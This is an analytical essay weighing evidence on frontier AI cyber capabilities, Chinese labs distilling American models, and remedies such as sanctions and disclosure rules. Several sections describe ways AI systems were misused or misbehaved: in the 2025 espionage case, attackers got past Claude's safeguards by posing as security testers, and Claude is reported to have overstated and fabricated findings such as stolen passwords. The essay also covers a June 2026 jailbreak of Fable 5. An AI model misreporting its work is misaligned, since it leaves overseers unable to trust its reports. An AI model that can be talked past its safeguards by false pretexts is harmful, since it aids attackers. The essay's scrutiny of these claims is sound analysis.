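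Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Luck could explain that rise, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. The newer version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

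The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the results are good evidence that the model could take over a neglected network, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a well-guarded one, such as a bank's.

A rival's model gives some further support. In February 2026 the institute estimated that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in November. It then found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. So Anthropic didn't invent the danger to promote its product, though OpenAI soon had a model that was also above the trend.

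The claim about particular flaws is harder to check, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. One partial solution is to publish a hash, a short string of characters that is computed from a document but can't practically be used to recover it. According to a commenter in a Hacker News discussion posted by Palmik, Anthropic published hashes of the bugs it had found. Once the software's makers have repaired a bug, Anthropic can publish its description, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had written the description before it published the hash. That would prove that Anthropic knew about the bug, but not that the model found it without help. An outsider would also want to know how many false alarms engineers had to discard for each real flaw, and how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with the same computing power.

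Other people sometimes claimed more than Anthropic did. In June a story spread that Mythos had breached classified systems at the National Security Agency. It started when Shashank Joshi of The Economist quoted Senator Mark Warner. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Joshi then explained that people had stripped the quotation of crucial context.

The confirmed findings support giving defenders a head start with such models. They are irrelevant to whether a French hospital should have to wait longer for access than an American one, and barely relevant to who should be allowed to buy chips.

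### The weakness in Fable 5

Amazon's researchers reported in June 2026 that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) describes the result as exposing the cyber capabilities of Mythos, which shares Fable's underlying model. Anthropic acknowledged the weakness but said the software flaws it revealed were minor and that rival models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

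The basic fact is settled because both companies agree on it, and Anthropic had every reason to deny it. Amazon's motives were mixed, since it invests in Anthropic and sells rival models. Roytburg adds that Amazon owed more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter to Anthropic, but one analyst told her that Amazon was losing to other frontier labs and wouldn't suffer much if the leader had a setback. Some reports suggested that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before it told the White House, which would fit honest concern better than sabotage.

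Researchers still dispute how much the weakness helped an attacker, and few outsiders had a chance to find out. Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the government's order took it offline. By the time it returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique, so anyone who tests the model today is testing a different system.

Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is plausible but limited. The British institute also found little difference between Mythos Preview and its rivals on easier, isolated tasks, but Mythos Preview stood out on long attacks. It therefore matters whether the weakness let users get an occasional answer or run a whole attack. A fair test would give the same tasks to Fable 5 with the safeguards bypassed, to Mythos 5 and to GPT-5.5, and compare how far each got. A government institute could run it without publishing anything dangerous. The Commerce Department's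 first letter to Anthropic included no such comparison and gave no details of the security concern.

The comparison is also awkward for Anthropic, which kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April because of its hacking skill, then played down a leak of that skill in June. Both positions can be right if only a little leaked. GPT-5.5 may have been too dangerous as well, in which case the comparison would support restricting both models.

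Dozens of security executives sided with Anthropic in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. They called the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode who signed the letter, told Roytburg that the usual response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. He complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding. The signatories know the field well, but many of them use such models to find flaws in their own code, so they also had something to lose from the order. Their letter is good evidence about what coding models normally do, but weaker evidence about this jailbreak, because outside experts can't judge unpublished results.

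A weakness like this justifies a repair, and perhaps a short withdrawal during the repair, but a worldwide ban on foreign users needs evidence that the model gave attackers much more than they could get elsewhere. The law firm Paul, Weiss thought Mythos was unlikely to be a "unicorn", because other developers had or would soon have models with similar capabilities. If so, removing one model would have protected people only briefly.

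### From distillation to chip controls

In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. It wrote that the labs' fast progress had misled people into thinking that export controls were ineffective, when much of that progress came from American models. It also argued that distillation reinforces the case for controlling advanced chips, because distilling at scale "requires access to advanced chips".

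Outsiders can check this reasoning even though they can't check Anthropic's logs. If every count in the disclosure is correct, the labs' progress is weaker evidence that the controls failed, but the counts are not evidence that the controls work.

Nor does the distillation itself. A lab that is short of chips would very likely distil, but so might a lab with plenty, such as xAI, which has admitted to partly distilling OpenAI's models. Suppose a lab would distil with probability 0.95 if the controls were hurting it and 0.8 if they weren't. Learning that it distilled would then multiply the odds that the controls were hurting it by

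0.95 / 0.8 = 1.19

which raises a 50% belief to 54%.

Anthropic's claim that distillation needs advanced chips depends on which part of the work it means. Anthropic's chips, or a cloud company's, produce the answers. The Chinese lab then has to train on them, and a common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per active weight per token. By Lambert's higher estimate, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 400 billion tokens. For a model that uses about 50 billion weights at a time, one pass through all of that text takes

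6 × 50 billion × 400 billion = 1.2 × 10^23 operations

An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would need about 84,000 hours for this, or 3% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the main training of V3. A cluster of 758 H100s, just small enough to fall outside the November rule on remote access, could finish in under five days.

Chip controls therefore do little to limit the imitation stage. They matter more for pre-training and reinforcement learning, but a lab needs chips for those whether or not it distils. Anthropic also wrote that distillation undermines export controls by letting foreign labs close the gap through other means. That is hard to deny and is a reason to stop distillation, but on its own it makes chip controls look less effective.

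Latent Space, an AI newsletter, noted that the disclosure came while Amodei was calling for stricter export controls and shortly before DeepSeek released its V4 model. The timing may explain why Anthropic included the passage on chips, but it is no reason to doubt the accusations. OpenAI and Google had made similar ones that month.

Two months later the White House made the same charge in a memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The word "appear" matters because a model that matches American ones only on tests would be less of a threat than one that is equally capable.

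### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI), and lists the models each company allegedly used. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

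*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) calls the level of detail "unusually specific". The details also allow outsiders to find mistakes, including in the dates for DeepSeek.

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected data from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out later.

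| Models listed as sources | Released | Before R1? | Before mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, two Gemini 2.5 previews | February to May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't the exact names of any OpenAI models. They may refer to GPT-4o mini or to the small versions of GPT-4.1.

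The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean whole model families, which would be a fairly innocent explanation for part of the discrepancy. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 and V3.2 later that year. What the agencies wrote about MiniMax fits this reading. They listed Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which had come out in October, so they probably meant M2's successors too. But this doesn't explain the date range. Only OpenAI's circle of testers was using GPT-5 by mid-2025, and it would be strange if that included DeepSeek. Most likely, somebody merged records from a longer period under one heading and didn't correct the dates. The agencies don't appear to have explained the discrepancy.

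It also affects their claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so only text collected by December 2024 matters, and very few of the twelve models existed then. A simpler reason the figure can mislead is that people compared DeepSeek's spending on computing power for one model with the entire budgets of American labs, as Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3*.

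Some other entries are merely odd. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had openly published, so training on its outputs would not have required access to anything restricted. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model whose outputs would have had little training value by then.

The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Lambert doubts that this was enough time for Fable 5 to help train K3, since a lab has a long series of training steps to complete after the imitation stage.

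Mowshowitz, writing soon after K3's release, thought Moonshot had clearly distilled Claude and had probably relied largely on Fable. A few days of extra training just before release would have been technically possible, as the arithmetic above suggests. But K3's resemblance to Claude is poor evidence for Fable in particular, because Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models for months. Mowshowitz also reports a theory that K3 is weak at hacking because Fable refuses such requests, but the person who proposed it had seen the same weakness in all open-weight models, including ones that can't have been trained on Fable's answers.

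The agencies' finding may be partly a guess. Anthropic's logs could show that Moonshot's accounts queried Fable 5 in July, but only Moonshot's records could show that the answers went into K3 rather than its successor. Moonshot might also have obtained such answers without querying Fable, since labs can buy other people's conversations with American models. Martindale (2026) calls this route elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

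Some passages in the advisory suggest that the agencies knew more than American labs had already reported. According to CyberInsider, the agencies described systems that strip identifying data from requests, switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and check whether a provider has deliberately degraded its answers. An American lab would have trouble learning about that last system from its own traffic. The agencies may have used intelligence, a leak or Chinese companies' own technical papers, and they had good reasons not to reveal which. So it's reasonable to take the general account seriously but give little weight to any single entry in the lists, because many of the entries an outsider can check have something wrong with them.

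China's government did not address any of these points. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China's AI came from self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). By September 10, neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, any of the companies had answered the specific allegations (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*), including the dates, which would have been easy to address.

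An earlier statement from China's Ministry of Commerce came closer to a real rebuttal. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), issued in July after American officials threatened sanctions, the spokesperson noted the "extremely short interval" between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. This resembles Lambert's argument about Fable and K3 and, like that argument, it doesn't rule out distillation from older models. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, which may well be true but doesn't explain the false accounts.

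In their main recommendations, the agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious traffic, share information about it, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Those recommendations did not include chip controls. Detecting suspicious traffic and sharing information about it are sensible even if half the details in the advisory are wrong. Altering answers requires more confidence, because a legitimate customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

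The main harm the agencies named was a threat to American technological leadership, which is partly a commercial concern. CNAS (2026) makes the military case more directly. It cites a Chinese army unit, responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is evidence of how the army uses Chinese models, but it doesn't show that those models would have been too weak for the job without distillation.

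### The espionage campaign of 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic said it had confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

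Anthropic didn't define what the percentage measures. In one example it gave, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was about 1% to 14%. By that measure, 80% to 90% is a plausible, even modest, figure for Claude's share. But people also chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and approved each escalation. The human share would be much larger if measured by important decisions.

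Nearly everything else depends on Anthropic's word. It named no victims and published no evidence for its "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group. The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had put the peak rate at thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second, so the original rate was at least a hundred times too high. Anthropic deserves credit for the quick correction, but readers couldn't have noticed the error themselves. Even the lower rate implies that software was sending the requests rather than a person typing, but it doesn't show how much judgement was left to Claude.

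Security researchers mostly complained about missing technical detail. Reports on hacking groups usually include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruders. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who found none in Anthropic's report, and notes that Anthropic also didn't name any of the hacking tools. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had included indicators in its report on another group that it believed was using AI.

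Anthropic has a partial defence for not publishing indicators of the attack. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, so signatures for those tools would also have matched a lot of innocent activity. It also said it had informed the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and it may have given them indicators privately. Still, it could have published internet addresses or the names of the tools at little apparent risk.

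Anthropic sees what Claude does and writes, but it doesn't see inside the victims' networks. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have stolen passwords that didn't work. A log in which Claude reports a successful break-in is therefore weak evidence that one happened. Anthropic said it had validated the successful intrusions but didn't say how. The victims, or any government agency that examined their systems, could confirm them.

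Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected for a different reason. When Senator Chris Murphy responded to the announcement by calling for tougher regulation, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta published open models, so he had an interest too, though The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that he was reportedly about to leave the company.

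His accusation fits the facts poorly. Anthropic disclosed that the attackers had used its own closed model, and it recommended better defences, safeguards and information sharing. It didn't ask for limits on open models. An advocate of such limits could argue that Anthropic could detect the attackers and ban their accounts, which would have been impossible if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines. But the attackers had also got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers, which is embarrassing for a closed-model provider to admit.

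The admission makes it more likely that some such misuse took place, as do earlier findings by Volexity and OpenAI that hackers with suspected links to China were using AI. Outsiders still can't tell from this evidence whether the attack was the first of its kind, which is the claim that made news. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to emphasise Claude's capabilities, since it used the announcement to recommend AI for defence. A press account kept by the AI Incident Database describes outside researchers as much more measured about the discovery's significance.

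Official attention soon made the claims look better established than they were. MITRE, a nonprofit, added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. It was more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, naming only a "likely China nexus" group, but its description otherwise follows Anthropic's closely. A witness from Anthropic appeared at a House hearing on December 17. Rob Lee of the security training company SANS then described the attack as "something that actually happened" to approximately 30 US targets (Lee, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*), although Anthropic had said the targets were spread across several countries.

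Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst also largely accepted Anthropic's account. Eight of the nine footnotes in their December 2 letter to the National Cyber Director cite Anthropic, and the ninth cites a statute. But Hassan and Ernst (2025) rightly asked when Anthropic had told the government, which agencies had investigated, and whether any of the attackers' targets were American agencies or contractors. Public answers would do more to confirm the campaign than anything Anthropic could add.

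## Proposed remedies and whom each would protect

In a memorandum of April 23, 2026, known as NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign developers, mainly in China, of distilling American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to warning American companies about such campaigns, helping them coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser who signed it, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models.

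The memorandum imposed no penalties. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. But officials, lawmakers and think tanks have proposed many remedies, and the table compares the main ones.

| Remedy | Channel it closes | Enforcement | Who pays | Gain to incumbents beyond security |
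|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and shared warnings | Model outputs, in part | Labs can act now, but resellers adapt | Labs, and customers blocked by mistake | Small if labs share only signs of fraud |
| Fraud prosecutions | Outputs obtained through false accounts | Weak in China, better against resellers elsewhere | Defendants and taxpayers | Small |
| Sanctions under the model-theft bill | Outputs | Strong against firms that need American business | Chinese labs and their American partners | Covers foreign rivals that committed no fraud |
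| Entity List | Chips and other goods | Depends on officials' willingness to act | Listed firms and their suppliers | Moderate |
| Property rights in outputs | Outputs | Strong in America, weak in China | American startups and researchers | Large |
| Limits on using Chinese open-weight models | None abroad; reduces use at home | Good for federal contracts, poor for private use | American users | Small for contracts, large for a general ban |

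### Whether distillation is theft

Bahrad Sokhansanj argues that distillation isn't theft under copyright, patent or trade-secret law. His argument is most open to challenge on trade secrets, where it relies on ordinary answers being available to any customer. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a company collected a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed. A lab could likewise argue that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more about Claude than any one customer could learn. Sokhansanj replies that the quotes came from a proprietary database and that the case also involved allegations of copied code.

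He concedes that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. In October Anthropic reported attempts to extract Claude's reasoning traces. According to Zhou, it responded by stopping users from editing conversation history. Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards sharply reduced the extraction implies that distillers had been getting some of the reasoning. If they got the full traces, a trade-secret claim over those traces looks much stronger than one over ordinary answers.

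Supporters of stronger remedies say existing law is too weak for the scale of the problem. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that extracted capabilities taken together may count as a trade secret, though it admits that this would be "a novel interpretation". It also calls distillation intellectual-property theft that deserves a precautionary response "regardless of" how well it currently works. That goes too far, because the size of the harm determines how burdensome a remedy can justifiably be. IAPS is more convincing when it says that detection alone won't deter labs that lose only a few accounts when caught.

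Authors sued Anthropic over about seven million pirated books. As Fudan University recounts, a California court held in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims about the pirated copies proceed, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The court thus treated training on a text separately from how the company obtained it. Applied to distillation, the same distinction would allow training on a model's answers but punish the use of false accounts to get them.

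A new property right in model outputs would remove that distinction. It would do little against a lab in Hangzhou, which can ignore an American court, but it would let frontier labs sue startups and universities that had paid for every output. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions for fraud, warns that stopping distillation altogether would "artificially protect two or three frontier labs" and disadvantage every other developer.

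### Prosecuting the fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. Department policy forbade this, but he was entitled to use the database, so the Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract but probably doesn't commit a computer crime.

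The CFAA case is stronger when a customer returns under a false name after the provider has cut them off. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered others' credentials to extract records from a public state website. A CFAA prosecution would thus target deception, not openly acknowledged training. American prosecutors would have trouble reaching a lab's engineers in China, but they could pursue resellers who live, travel or keep money in countries that cooperate with the United States.

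### Account checks and shared warnings

Labs can tighten identity checks without a new law, but distillers are rare among their customers, so even an accurate check catches mostly innocent people. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are distillers. A check catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

distillers flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

innocent customers flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

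Fewer than one in a hundred of the customers this check flags are distillers, so a provider should use it to decide whom to investigate, not to close accounts automatically.

Mistakes do more harm when providers share them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting these exchanges. The law generally lets competitors cooperate if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but an agreement to refuse the same customers can be an illegal boycott. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of technical evidence would probably survive a legal challenge, though cautious company lawyers will hold it back until the government gives clearer guidance.

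In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and Congress wrote that protection into law the next year. Sokhansanj and Just Security's contributor disagree about sanctions, but both want similar protection for sharing information about distillation.

The exemption should cover sharing evidence of fraud but not joint decisions about whom to serve. Network addresses and patterns of coordinated queries help another lab spot the same fraud. But if Anthropic closed a startup's account for building a competing product and passed its name to OpenAI and Google, the startup could lose all three suppliers without having deceived anyone.

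The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill proposed in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) notes that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. IAPS expects such standards to help smaller providers most, because they lack the big labs' expertise. That benefit depends on the standards staying affordable.

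### Sanctions and the Entity List

The main bill on distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, H.R. 8283. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

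The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as introduced, would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign distillers and the resellers who supply them with accounts. The department would publish the distillers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The president could then freeze the property of identified companies, and a government committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. Only attacks after the initial assessment would trigger that vote, so the 2026 campaigns could lead to sanctions but not to a vote.

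The bill's definition of an attack is much broader than the one in most speeches about it. It includes using false credentials or bypassing access controls, but also violating terms that forbid training another model on the outputs. The bill covers any foreign person, not just those in China or Russia. A university group in Toronto that openly trained a competing model on Claude's answers could qualify, while two American founders in Boston who did the same could not. The government would probably leave the Toronto group alone. Still, a lab could expand the list of punishable conduct by rewriting its terms of use.

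Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants Congress to define an attack as intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. With those changes, the bill would serve nearly the same security purpose and give the labs much less power over lawful competitors.

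FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets China get round the chip controls by distilling American models. Sanctions could make distillation riskier for a lab that wants American customers or investors, but they could also hurt American companies. Just Security notes that freezing a lab's property would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for firms that have built products on its open-weight models. Sanctions on Moonshot could therefore discourage Americans from using Kimi even without a formal ban, which would benefit the closed-model labs whose complaints led to the sanctions.

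The government can also use an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which requires at least five of twelve listed kinds of sanctions against foreigners involved in serious trade-secret theft. In October 2026 the State Department used similar wording to justify sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026), an Associated Press story. One target was a startup programme that had given Ding's company seed money, which shows how far such sanctions can extend. The case doesn't establish that distillation counts as theft, because Ding stole from his employer.

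Adding a lab to the Entity List would make it harder for the lab to buy American goods, but Chinese labs already need licences for advanced chips. A listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading the lab's models, and it doesn't clearly cover API queries, because asking a model a question probably isn't an export. Zhipu was already on the list when it released what NIST called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), so the listing didn't prevent the release, though it may have slowed Zhipu.

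Enforcement also depends on who can influence the officials. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. A proposed listing reportedly stalled for months before BIS made it on November 23. Just Security argues that sanctions work best when the president can hold them back in return for better behaviour. That is true, but discretion also gives companies a reason to lobby, whether for tighter controls or looser ones.

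### Chinese models in American products

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigators examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

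The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning from Congress, and taxpayers later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is fair about the cost of removal but weaker on control, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without any connection to the developer. The chairmen answer that a model may have hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They also fear that Chinese developers will raise prices or restrict access once customers depend on them. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would cover the overseas deployment of some models but not API access (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)).

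The chairmen's report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, standards for tracing where a model came from, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a bar on their use in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These restrictions on use are much narrower than a general ban, and cheap American open-weight models would compete with both the closed labs and the Chinese models.

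A wider ban would be harder to justify. The chairmen cite a series of attacks on South Korean banks by someone who used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping DoorDash from using DeepSeek would not have protected those banks, because the attacker could still have downloaded the model. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairmen recognised that Chinese models offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary ones. If Washington removed that alternative before an American one was ready, the closed labs would gain many of the customers.

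Requiring companies to disclose which models their products contain would cost much less. Anysphere launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers found out from a name in the software's responses. Under a disclosure rule, customers would have known this, and a bank or a water utility could have decided for itself whether to use the product.

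The Department of Homeland Security went further on government computers in an order published on October 19, which told 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them, including other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says the order cites the risk of federal data reaching China and that no public evidence shows agencies were using DeepSeek. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that the department did not specify the security threats. The data risk is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's own app, but not to ban a copy of the model that runs on an agency's computers and sends nothing out. Justifying a ban on that copy requires evidence about the model's behaviour. China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security to suppress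 Chinese companies (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

### Safeguards against self-serving rules

Congress could make any of these powers harder to misuse. The June order against Anthropic showed that the clearest need is a proper process for blocking models. A statute could let officials block a model for two weeks in an emergency. To extend the block, they would have to give written reasons, compare the model with others already on sale, and let the developer and its customers challenge the decision in court. The comparison would also protect developers from competitors, because if Amazon or anyone else reported a weakness in a rival's model, officials would have to check whether other models gave attackers the same help.

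Restrictions on a particular capability should also expire unless officials can show that they still work. The House chairmen report that in September an unnamed American lab found Zhipu's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from general sale five months earlier. If the lab is right, a rule meant to keep that skill from attackers would have lost most of its security value, but it could have kept protecting a company's market share for years. The Entity List favors keeping restrictions in place, since the committee that runs it can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

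An expiry date can also end a useful rule because lawmakers are too busy to renew it. The legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats, for example, was due to lapse on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. A longer term with a required review would suit rules that impose little burden, while bans and sanctions should have shorter terms.

Published evidence would help outsiders judge whether a penalty is fair. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence behind every name on the attackers list, even if the sources stay secret. The bill would bar the State Department from publishing a lab's confidential information without permission, so a lab could get a competitor listed while keeping its own records hidden. Congress could require a lab that asks for a listing to let the government publish its counts and explain how it identified the culprit.

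Some evidence might be easy for outsiders to check. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Many of these Chinese models have public weights, so if the government released its method, researchers anywhere could repeat the test. Publishing the method would help distillers remove the watermarks from future models, but not from the weights already online.

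The most useful missing evidence is how much distillation helps. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study whether it improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help. The Just Security contributor also admits that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab, and differs from Sokhansanj mainly in supporting sanctions now rather than waiting for the evidence.

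CAISI could train some copies of the same open-weight model on answers from Claude and others on answers from freely available models, then compare their hacking skills. This would give a better idea of how much a developer can gain from Claude's answers, though it wouldn't reveal what Moonshot did. Since its parent department also runs the export controls, CAISI should publish its data and let outside researchers repeat the work.

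Only someone with access to the labs' records can check the counts. Evaluators placed inside a lab could examine how it links accounts to a Chinese company, how many of its suspicions were wrong, and whether American competitors were also distilling its models. They would need the right to publish unwelcome findings, and funding that the lab couldn't withdraw. The lab could reasonably ask them to leave out customers' private conversations and details that would help distillers avoid detection. Similar access to a chipmaker's sales records would help test its claims about smuggling.
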